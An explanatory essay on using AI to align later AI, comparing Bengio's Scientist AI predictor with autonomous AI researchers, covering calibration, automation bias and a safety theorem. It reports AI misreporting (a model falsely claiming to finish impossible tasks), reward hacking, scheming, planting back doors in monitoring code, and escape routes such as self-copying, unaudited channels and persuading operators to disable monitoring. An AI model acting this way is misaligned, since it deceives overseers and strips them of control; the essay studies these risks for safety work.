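# When an AI used to align later AI is subtly flawed: how bad the failure is and whether it can be undone, for predictors and for autonomous researchers

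## The two plans and the ways each can be slightly wrong

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. For most of its history, people did this work themselves by reading a system's outputs, testing it for bad behaviour and adjusting its training. The work gets harder as systems grow more capable, and several researchers and companies now propose to give part of it to AI. In a bootstrapping plan, each AI system helps make the next, more capable one safe.

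Such a plan inherits the faults of the AI it starts from. Obvious faults matter less, because a laboratory would notice absurd answers and stop using the AI. A subtly misaligned AI has wrong answers or aims that ordinary use and testing have not revealed, so the laboratory keeps relying on it.

The damage a subtle flaw causes depends partly on what the AI does. A predictor answers questions with probabilities and leaves all action to people. An autonomous researcher is an AI agent that plans and carries out research over many steps, with tools and little supervision.

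### Why use AI to align AI

The usual argument for using AI to align later AI is about speed. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up the building of more capable AI. In the other, safe access to capable AI speeds up safety work. If the first loop takes off while safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, they will probably run out of time.

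Carlsmith also argues that building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. The term, which he borrows, means an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence could do the same research, so anyone able to build one unaided could also build an alignment MVP, and would then have much faster help with the rest of the work. He thinks an MVP is in fact much easier to build, though he grants that this is disputable and that people may fail to build even that. He lists alternatives, including a long global pause and faster human thinking through brain emulation, but would not rely on any of them.

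People can stay involved in the research while using an alignment MVP. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the stage at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. Before that stage, people can still reject the AI's recommendations, but this only helps if they can tell when a recommendation is wrong.

### The predictor

The leading proposal for a predictor is the Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out as a research plan. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, is the scientific director of LawZero, an organisation that works on the design.

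The system has two parts. A world model generates theories, in the form of statements about causes and effects, that could explain a fixed body of data. It weights each theory by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of a theory once the data are in. The last term is the prior, the starting belief, which favours short theories. Each extra bit of description halves the prior, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and returns the probability of an answer. Ideally it averages all the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. That sum is far too large to compute exactly, so a neural network approximates it.

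The averaging matters for safety. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, but only one implies that an action is harmful. A model trained in the ordinary way may settle on either theory and give a confident answer. The Scientist AI should keep both and report a substantial probability of harm.

The design also treats text differently from how an ordinary language model does. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio uses the example of people who write that the Earth is flat. The training data would record that somebody made the claim. The system must assign a probability to the Earth being flat as a separate, unobserved fact. A group's false belief may explain the text better than a flat planet does. A user can then ask what is true about the world, whereas a language model trained on human text mostly gives what a person would say.

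Bengio and colleagues base their case for safety on three pillars of agency: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system), and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would eliminate most of the risk of losing control. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but is supposed to have no goals, and its only action is to output a probability. It also keeps no memory between questions, so a goal has nowhere to persist.

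The proposal has three intended uses. Scientists could use the system to speed up their research. It could serve as a guardrail that blocks an answer or action when the predicted chance of harm passes a set limit. And it could help people build more capable AI safely, which makes the proposal a bootstrapping plan. For this third use, researchers would use the system to investigate whether an assuredly safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. The system could suggest the experiments most likely to decide between competing theories, and humans would run them. Bengio and colleagues warn that an untrusted agent in the same role might propose code with back doors that nobody can find.

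Anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal, taking that action, feeding back the result and asking again. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans to build agents from the predictor in roughly this way, with extra safeguards. Software would then take the actions instead of people, so the claim that the system has few affordances would no longer hold.

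### The autonomous researcher

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) outline the other plan most clearly in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and describe the plan in order to criticise it.

The plan treats AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates from all the evidence how likely Agent N+1 is to be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that likelihood is low enough, the laboratory deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. The plan requires an Agent 0 that is not scheming, and steps small enough that each agent can handle the research needed to align its successor.

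Early on, agents write code, run experiments and build tests, while people choose the targets and decide what the results mean. Later, the agents also invent new methods and measures, and increasingly write the safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the remaining human role to that of a funding body reviewing a grant's results.

Laboratories are somewhere in the early stage. The figures below are all self-reported. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research. OpenAI's November update of the same title (2026) estimated that the agents' success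 rate had risen since March from 23% to 46% on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

Some of that gain may only reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate, according to a warning from OpenAI reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI's post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for two recent models.

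Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads." Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that the company puts this share at 26%, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic does not claim full autonomy in any area it measured. Human review is already limited in places. One monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts each week, and about 50 of them reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, which is a small-scale version of the bootstrapping problem.

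*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a small working case of one model aligning another, in which Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the checkpoint's alignment scores close to those of the version Anthropic released. The experiment covered only ten known kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, so it provides little evidence about failures that nobody has yet described.

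The predictor has no comparable record. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats the design formally, but for the step that sorts claims from facts it gives requirements and no finished algorithm. Comparing the two plans therefore means comparing a design on paper with agents that people already use and whose faults they have had a chance to see.

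### One decision, four kinds of flaw

Suppose a laboratory has trained a system more capable than anything it has released and must decide whether to deploy it. Under the predictor plan, staff describe the system and the conditions of release to a predictor and ask how likely serious harm would be. If the answer is above a limit they set beforehand, they hold the system back. Under the researcher plan, many copies of an autonomous researcher spend weeks testing the system and deliver an overall safety assessment. In both cases a group of people makes the final decision, and the AI they consulted is slightly wrong. The most serious mistake would be a false negative, a judgement that the system is safe when it is not, whereas wrongly judging it unsafe would waste the laboratory's time and money.

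The AI might be wrong in at least four ways.

Random error has no pattern, so an estimate can be too high on one question and too low on the next. For example, a script might accidentally lose a few test transcripts and slightly shift the measured rate of bad behaviour.

A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When it is systematically miscalibrated, its errors are in the same direction. Suppose the training data contain few records of agents that run unattended for weeks, and the predictor rates the dangers of such agents too low every time. Asking it again, or averaging over many such questions, will not correct the error. Similarly, if an autonomous researcher produces ten studies that share one false assumption, they can be mistaken for ten independent reasons to feel safe.

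Another flaw comes from training an agent to produce what humans approve of. If reviewers gave higher marks to confident reports, the agent may learn to present a thin set of tests as a thorough one, and it need not be planning to deceive anyone. Reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, is a similar flaw. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could detect the false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible, but reviewers of a safety assessment have no known answer to check it against.

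The last flaw is a hidden goal. While building the monitoring software for the new system, the agent might add a back door that later lets the system escape control. Bengio raises nearly the same case in the 80,000 Hours interview, where an AI plants back doors to help future versions of itself.

### What each design is meant to keep out

The Scientist AI's training is meant to exclude the last two flaws. The objective measures only how well the system explains a fixed set of data, so flattery doesn't improve its score, and the system gets no reward for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues also argue in the 2025 paper that a hidden agenda would make a theory longer, and so less probable from the start, and would use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions.

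These are reasons to expect no hidden goal, but they are weaker evidence than a check for one would be. The 2025 paper calls for more research on the threat. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that a goal-seeking process could in principle exist in the network's weights without appearing in its explanations. They respond with a theorem that, under stated assumptions, training rarely produces a dangerous predictor.

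The exclusion also depends on which predictor the laboratory has. The 2025 plan's short-term measure is to fine-tune an existing language model to serve as a guardrail. Such a model has already learned to imitate people and, in most cases, to please them. A laboratory that based its deployment decision on this stopgap would be relying on a model that is used as a predictor but has much the same training history as a chatbot.

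Random error and miscalibration remain even if everything works as designed. The 2026 paper uses "honest" to mean calibrated and non-strategic, and states that an honest predictor can be mistaken. Mistakes can arise in two ways. The network may approximate the true posterior poorly because computing power is limited, and more computing power reduces this error. Or the posterior itself may be wrong about the world because the data are too few or the starting beliefs are bad, in which case even a perfect approximation reproduces the mistake. The paper's guarantee covers the predictor's own possible misalignment, but not harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

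The autonomous researcher's design offers no such protection. The plan addresses only one flaw, the hidden goal. People confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming, and each generation then vouches for the next. Carlsmith sees three ways the plan could get past this flaw. Scheming may not arise in the AIs that laboratories want to use, developers may detect or prevent it, or they may get good research even from a scheming AI, an option he finds quite scary. The other three flaws remain in every case. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming so narrowly that an agent can occasionally hack its rewards and still pass, and they argue that agents with no hidden goal could still produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment.

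### Four questions to ask of an error

To judge how much trouble it is in, the laboratory needs to know the flaw's severity as well as its kind. Severity means how bad the consequences are if the harmful event happens. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish severity from likelihood, since an improbable event can be just as worrying as a probable one if it is bad enough. The same underestimate of risk does little harm when the new system can only draft letters, but a great deal when it can break into other companies' networks.

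For any error in the deployment decision, four further questions bear on severity:

- Can it be detected? Tests before release may expose it, or events afterwards may. It matters a good deal which comes first.
- Is it bounded? Some limit may cap the harm that one error can do, such as a small trial release, or an AI that can only return a number.
- Can it be corrected? Replacing a bad forecast with a better one is usually cheap. The harder part is removing the effects of what people did on the strength of the old one. A harm or decision is reversible if its effects can be removed at acceptable cost after somebody discovers it.
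- Does it compound? An error may stop with the decision it spoiled. It may also enter the data, the tests or the successor system that later decisions rely on, and make further errors larger or more likely.

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. For example, the laboratory might learn within a day of release that its forecast was far too low and still be unable to recall copies of the system that have already left its servers.

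## How a miscalibrated forecast turns into harm

A predictor only returns a number, so a wrong number can hurt someone only if people act on it. The deployment example has five steps: the question, the predictor's answer, someone's interpretation of that answer, the decision, and the decision's effect. An error can enter at any step before the last, and a later step can cancel it.

### From the question to the reader

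The decision can go wrong even when the forecast is right. For example, staff might ask how likely serious harm is in the first month after release, and the people deciding might take the answer to cover a year. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports a mild version of this problem. Panels of language models estimated risks in a ransomware scenario that human experts had already assessed, and the two sets of estimates differed systematically because the question was ambiguous about what to take as given. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, asked again and got consistent estimates.

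A correct forecast can also mislead readers when it is summarized. Summaries often replace "3%" with a word such as "unlikely", and a language model may write the summary. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models explain likelihood and uncertainty in words. The models were generally consistent, but their wording didn't match the probabilities well, and they did worse when they had to describe uncertainty. Giving them better statistics did not fix this. A board could therefore read a summary of a sound 3% forecast and think the risk is one in a thousand.

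Some forecasts also change the event they predict, which matters more once many decisions rely on the same predictor. The simpler case is a predictor that gets the number wrong.

### What calibration measures

Let p be the stated probability and let y equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor is perfectly calibrated when

P(y = 1 | p = q) = q, for every q.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) explains calibration with an example: of 100 events that a model gives a 70% chance, about 70 should happen. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%, and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − y)²,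 where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Calibration describes groups of forecasts, so it guarantees little about any single one. Suppose half of all new systems carry a 6% risk of serious harm and the other half carry none. A predictor that outputs 3% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the laboratory can't use it to tell the dangerous systems from the safe ones.

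Averages can also hide rare errors. Suppose a predictor answers 10,000 questions and is well calibrated on all but ten, which are about releasing dangerous systems. It gives each of those ten a 1% risk when the true risk is 30%. If it also correctly gives 1% to 990 ordinary questions, about 13 of those 1,000 events will happen instead of 10. The gap between the predicted and actual rates for those 1,000 questions is 0.29 percentage points, which adds only 0.03 points to the average calibration error over all 10,000. The predictor would look well calibrated overall even though it understated the risk thirtyfold on the most important questions.

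Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a case where a standard score failed to reflect large errors. They gave language models reports from a simulated strategy game and asked them to answer yes or no questions, such as whether a treasury would exceed its earlier size, and to forecast a range of percentiles for the future value itself. More capable models did better on the yes or no questions (a rank correlation of +0.45 between capability and accuracy) but worse on the full range at the longest horizon (−0.42). The pattern recurred with real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

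The more capable models recognised rapid growth and projected it too far, so when growth stopped, the top of their range was far above the outcome. In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Such errors would make a laboratory too cautious if the growing quantity were a danger and too confident if it were a defence. A good score on yes-or-no questions would not have revealed the problem.

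### When an error changes the decision

An error in the forecast does no harm unless it changes what the laboratory does. Let B be the benefit of releasing the system, L the loss if serious harm follows, and p the probability of that harm. Release is worthwhile on average when pL is less than B, so the highest acceptable risk is

t = B / L.

With a benefit of $10 million and a possible loss of $1 billion, the limit is 1%.

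Suppose the true risk is 3%. If the predictor forecasts 2%, it is wrong, but the laboratory still holds the system back. If it forecasts 0.5%, the laboratory releases the system and accepts an expected loss of $30 million for a benefit of $10 million. The mistake costs $20 million on average, which is L × (p − t). A forecast of 0.5% when the true risk is 0.01% is fifty times too high, but it doesn't change the laboratory's decision because both numbers are below the limit.

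Under the formula, releasing and holding back are almost equally good when the true risk is close to the limit, so a wrong choice does little harm. But small errors matter more when the possible loss is catastrophic. If the loss were a hundred times larger, the limit would fall to 0.01%, and the predictor would have to distinguish a risk of one in ten thousand from one in a thousand. An error of a tenth of a percentage point, too small for any ordinary calibration test to detect, could then lead to the wrong decision.

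People also have to choose the limit, which the 2025 paper on the Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues leaves to society's tolerance for risk. If the laboratory underestimates L, it will set the limit too high and may release a dangerous system even if the forecast is accurate.

### Choosing the design that looks safest

So far the laboratory has asked about one system, but it is more likely to compare many versions and pick the one with the lowest estimated risk. Picking this way adds another error, which *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named. When people rank options by uncertain estimates and take the best, they tend to take one whose estimate was too favourable, and the result disappoints them.

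Suppose a team estimates the risk of a hundred designs, each with a true risk of 3%. The estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of a hundred such estimates will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the design that looks safest will have an estimated risk of about 0.5%. The team will underestimate that design's risk sixfold, even though it assessed each design without bias.

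The effect grows with the number of designs. The table applies the same assumptions and the 1% limit from the earlier example.

| Designs compared | Average estimate for the safest-looking design | Chance that it falls below the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90% |

None of these designs should pass. If the team checks only one, the estimate will almost always stop the release, but if it checks a hundred, it will nearly always find one that seems acceptable. An autonomous researcher would make this worse because it can write and test new versions far faster than people can.

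The effect in this example arises because the estimates, though unbiased, are badly calibrated. Estimates are unbiased if they average out to the true risk across designs that share that risk, and calibrated if designs given the same estimate have that risk on average. Every design rated at 0.5% in this example has a true risk of 3%, so the team should not have taken the 0.5% at face value.

A true posterior doesn't have this fault. Write θᵢ for the risk of design i, D for all the data, and mᵢ = E[θᵢ | D] for the posterior estimate. The team's choice, c, depends only on the data. Once D is known, c is known too, and so

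E[θ_c | D] = m_c.

The chosen design is on average exactly as risky as its estimate, however many designs the team compared. The posterior achieves this by pulling extreme estimates back towards what is normal for the group. If true risks vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and a raw estimate x has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

m = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (x − μ).

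If μ is 3% and τ and σ are both one percentage point, a raw estimate of 0.5% becomes 1.75%, which is above the limit. If the designs don't differ at all, as in the example, τ is zero and every estimate becomes 3%.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this kind, which they call "disciplined skepticism". A statistics blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that their analysis is hierarchical, meaning that it treats the options as members of a group and uses all of them to learn about the group. In the example, the spread of the hundred estimates would be about what their errors alone would produce, so the team could infer that the designs hardly differ and that the apparent winner was lucky.

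The Scientist AI's network only approximates the posterior, so its estimates will be slightly too high for some designs and slightly too low for others. Picking the design with the lowest estimate favours those whose estimates are too low. A prior that wrongly assumes designs differ widely can do the same damage, because it makes the correction too small. The proof above therefore protects the laboratory only as far as the approximation and the prior are good.

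In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the OpenAI model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed the unsuitable ones, which left 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%). Because the model chose the problems by its own estimates, some of the gap may come from selection, and the experiment's design can't separate that from overconfidence.

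The estimates still gave some indication of which problems the model would solve. In about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved problem a higher chance of success. A predictor with the same strengths and weaknesses could help a laboratory find the safest of its designs, but it would be a poor guide to whether that design was safe enough to release.

### How well calibrated current models are

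Most of the evidence comes from language models that forecast public events, since nobody has built the full Scientist AI. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five leading models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. When the models reported more than 90% confidence, 15% to 32% of their answers were wrong, depending on the model. Nel's overall calibration scores deserve less weight. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, which suggests it was reporting its confidence in whichever answer it had picked.

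Purpose-built forecasting systems do better. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were modestly ahead. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

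That claim is disputed. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them, a weakness it acknowledges. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed baseline, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the questions for which forecasters receive the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than that price and none reliably beat it. A system can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the market price, but the laboratory will have no such price for the risk of its unreleased system.

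Developers can also correct a model's probabilities afterwards. If events it puts at 90% happen only 75% of the time, they can adjust later forecasts to match. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that uses statistical corrections like this and matches superforecasters on ForecastBench, though it trails the consensus on a harder set of market questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of recent analyses, reports that such a correction improved forecasting bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But developers have to base the correction on similar questions whose answers are known, and there may be far too few of these for rare disasters.

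Lorenz and Fritz studied the question closest to the laboratory's. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, showed a panel of language models the other agents' results, and asked the models to estimate the hidden rate. For the two frontier models, the expected calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points, and their estimates were typically off by about five points. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates was off by 12 to 20 points.

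This is less reassuring for a release decision, for two reasons. First, on CyberGym, the largest of the three benchmarks, the biggest deviation came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Bootstrapping requires that kind of forecast at every step, since each system is meant to be more capable than the last. Second, a typical miss of five percentage points, though small when success rates range from 0 to 100%, is five times a limit of 1%.

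### Whether the person in between limits the damage

Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that understanding is inherently safer than acting. This is appealing partly because a prediction has no effect until somebody uses it. The person who reads it may have other information or notice that it looks odd, and can always refuse to act on it. A wrong forecast should therefore do less damage than an agent's wrong action, but how much less depends on how often people reject wrong answers from an AI that is usually right.

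Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can plant an error and know the correct diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. That group's average diagnostic score was 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the suggestions, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

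Other experiments measured how often people followed wrong advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 21 cases to each of 68 clinicians, most of them nurses, and made 11 of the recommendations wrong. The clinicians accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half, even though they learned after each case whether the advice had been correct and reported trusting the wrong recommendations less than the right ones. The participants came from an online panel that did not verify their licences with the researchers, so the exact rate may differ in a clinic.

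People who agree with a wrong suggestion may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. To account for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared doctors' diagnoses with and without the AI's suggestion visible. Thirteen family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, and the AI produced a diagnosis in all of them but showed it in only some. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't, after statistical adjustment. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 55.8%, but with so few doctors it could be due to chance.

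In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded each physician's answer before and after the physician saw the AI's. Forty-six dermatology physicians made 736 decisions. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases. Physicians kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources the AI cited supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to support it.

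These numbers are small, but they are directly relevant to subtle flaws because people were good at resisting advice that looked unsupported and poor at resisting advice that looked sound. A good track record may also weaken resistance. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions. When later suggestions were wrong, even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of those images correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right.

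Some results favour human checking. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which adopting a wrong AI answer harmed pathologists in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so the harm rate in those cases was 10%, still well below the rates in the other experiments.

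Rejecting the AI's answer can also lead to mistakes. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that clinicians who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 79.2% of the time, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected its answer, they were correct only 31.7% of the time. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI's help corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 right ones wrong, and overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. A laboratory that ignored its predictor might therefore make more mistakes in total, even though it would avoid those the predictor causes.

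Better procedures can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians saw ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three models of different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, supports the simpler rule that people should commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Laboratory staff could follow this rule by writing down their own risk estimate before they consult the predictor.

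That rule works best when people have a reasonable answer of their own. The dermatology physicians were right about 70% of the time without help, but staff who ask whether a new system's risk is 0.5% or 3% may have almost no independent basis for choosing. A release decision does have advantages over a test with written cases, since it can take weeks and involve several people with a great deal at stake. Even so, a subtly wrong forecast will usually look as well supported as a correct one, and the dermatology results suggest that people are least likely to resist wrong advice when it looks well supported.

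Human review therefore makes harm only modestly less likely. If reviewers caught half of all false negatives, they would halve the expected harm from those errors. Selection had a far larger effect in the example with a hundred designs, where picking the safest-looking one raised the chance that an unsafe design would pass from 2% to 90%. When reviewers miss an error, the released system is just as dangerous as if an agent had released it.

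When the predictor serves as a guardrail, even this protection is missing from individual decisions, because nobody reads the forecast before it takes effect.

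## Whether a catastrophe needs coordinated errors

When nobody reads a forecast before it takes effect, the damage depends on how often the predictor rates a harmful action as safe and how many such errors a disaster requires. In their 2026 paper on the disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues argue that the worst harms require many coordinated errors of this kind, and that their training method would almost never produce a predictor that makes them.

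The argument is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues derive a theorem from a list of requirements and report no experiments.

### Why the errors would have to fit together

The designers first choose a harmful event, H, and describe it in ordinary language. One example in the paper is an AI system escaping human oversight, which it could do by copying itself to an outside server, opening a communication channel that nobody audits, or persuading operators to switch off the monitoring. If a predictor checks every step, the escape succeeds only if the predictor rates each step as safe and its answers are consistent with one another and with whatever cover story explains them. These errors are coordinated, meaning that together they serve one outcome. The theorem covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones.

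A neural network starts with random settings, and training adjusts them to reduce a number called the loss. In this design, the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the true posterior. Networks with the same loss can be wrong about different things. One might be slightly off on thousands of unrelated questions about chemistry and football, while another makes most of its errors on questions about dangerous AI agents. Bengio and colleagues claim that at every level of loss, only a tiny share of the networks that training could produce have errors in the pattern that lets H happen.

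Training could still favour that tiny share. To prevent this, the design uses consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or penalises a predictor for what happens after it answers. Without those rewards and penalties, training could produce a dangerous network only by accident.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, gives the same intuition in simpler terms. Pursuing a lasting goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices, and a random network is unlikely to make them by chance. Training starts from such a network and moves it towards a posterior that has no preferences. The difficulty is making sure the network doesn't pick up a goal during training.

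### The guardrail rule

The theorem concerns a predictor that works behind a guardrail. The guardrail's rule uses log-odds, which are another way to write a probability p:

log-odds(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

When a risk is small, doubling it adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, whether it goes from 1% to 2% or from 0.001% to 0.002%.

Before the system releases an answer, it asks the predictor, Q, for the probability of H if it releases the answer and the probability of H if it withholds it. It then calculates

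rise = log-odds Q(H | release) − log-odds Q(H | withhold).

A negative rise counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if the rise is at least α, a limit the designers set. For example, suppose the predictor puts the chance of serious harm at 1% if the system withholds the answer and 3% if the system releases it. The log-odds are −4.60 and −3.48, so the rise is 1.12. With α set at 0.69, the guardrail would withhold the answer.

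This rule limits how much an answer adds to the risk, whereas the laboratory's 1% limit applied to the total risk. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. That assumption suits a release decision, since the laboratory can usually wait, but not a warning about an attack already under way. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

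### What counts as a dangerous predictor

A predictor could pass this check on every answer and still do harm over months of use. The definition of danger therefore looks at the whole period:

residual risk of Q = log-odds Pₙ(H | Q in use behind its guardrail) − log-odds Pₙ(H | system withholds every answer)

Pₙ is the true posterior after n items of data. As before, a negative value counts as zero. A predictor is dangerous if its residual risk is greater than A_safe, the largest total increase the designers will accept.

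The probabilities in this definition come from the posterior, not from the predictor's own estimates or the real chance of harm. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the posterior doesn't reflect it, and a predictor that misses it doesn't count as dangerous.

### The bound

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

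The networks that random initialization could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by their loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before any training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad times its initial value, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

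If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 100%. The hard part is showing that both numbers are small, and the theorem assumes that C_bad exists.

For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on geometry. A predictor can answer an enormous number of questions, and each answer can be wrong in its own way. In their simplest case, a network's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. If there are a million dimensions and H depends on 10,000 of them, those 10,000 carry 1% of the total squared error on average. The chance that they carry 2% or more is below 10^−849.

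The result changes if H depends on only three dimensions, because the chance that these carry at least twice their average share is then about 11%. Under this model, a harm that needs only a few errors is rare only if each of them must be much larger than the rest. The geometry therefore protects strongly against harms that need thousands of independent errors, but only weakly against those that need a few moderate ones.

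### Training that ignores consequences

The case for a small C_bad depends on consequence-invariant training, which bars using the consequences of the predictor's answers in the training objective, in updates to the network, or in the choice among saved versions. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Training may penalise a forecast for differing from the posterior, but not for causing an outcome somebody dislikes.

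Bengio and colleagues also state this requirement mathematically. Training should proceed in exactly the same way if someone swaps the labels of future events that the starting beliefs treat as equally likely, because there is no basis for favoring one of those futures.

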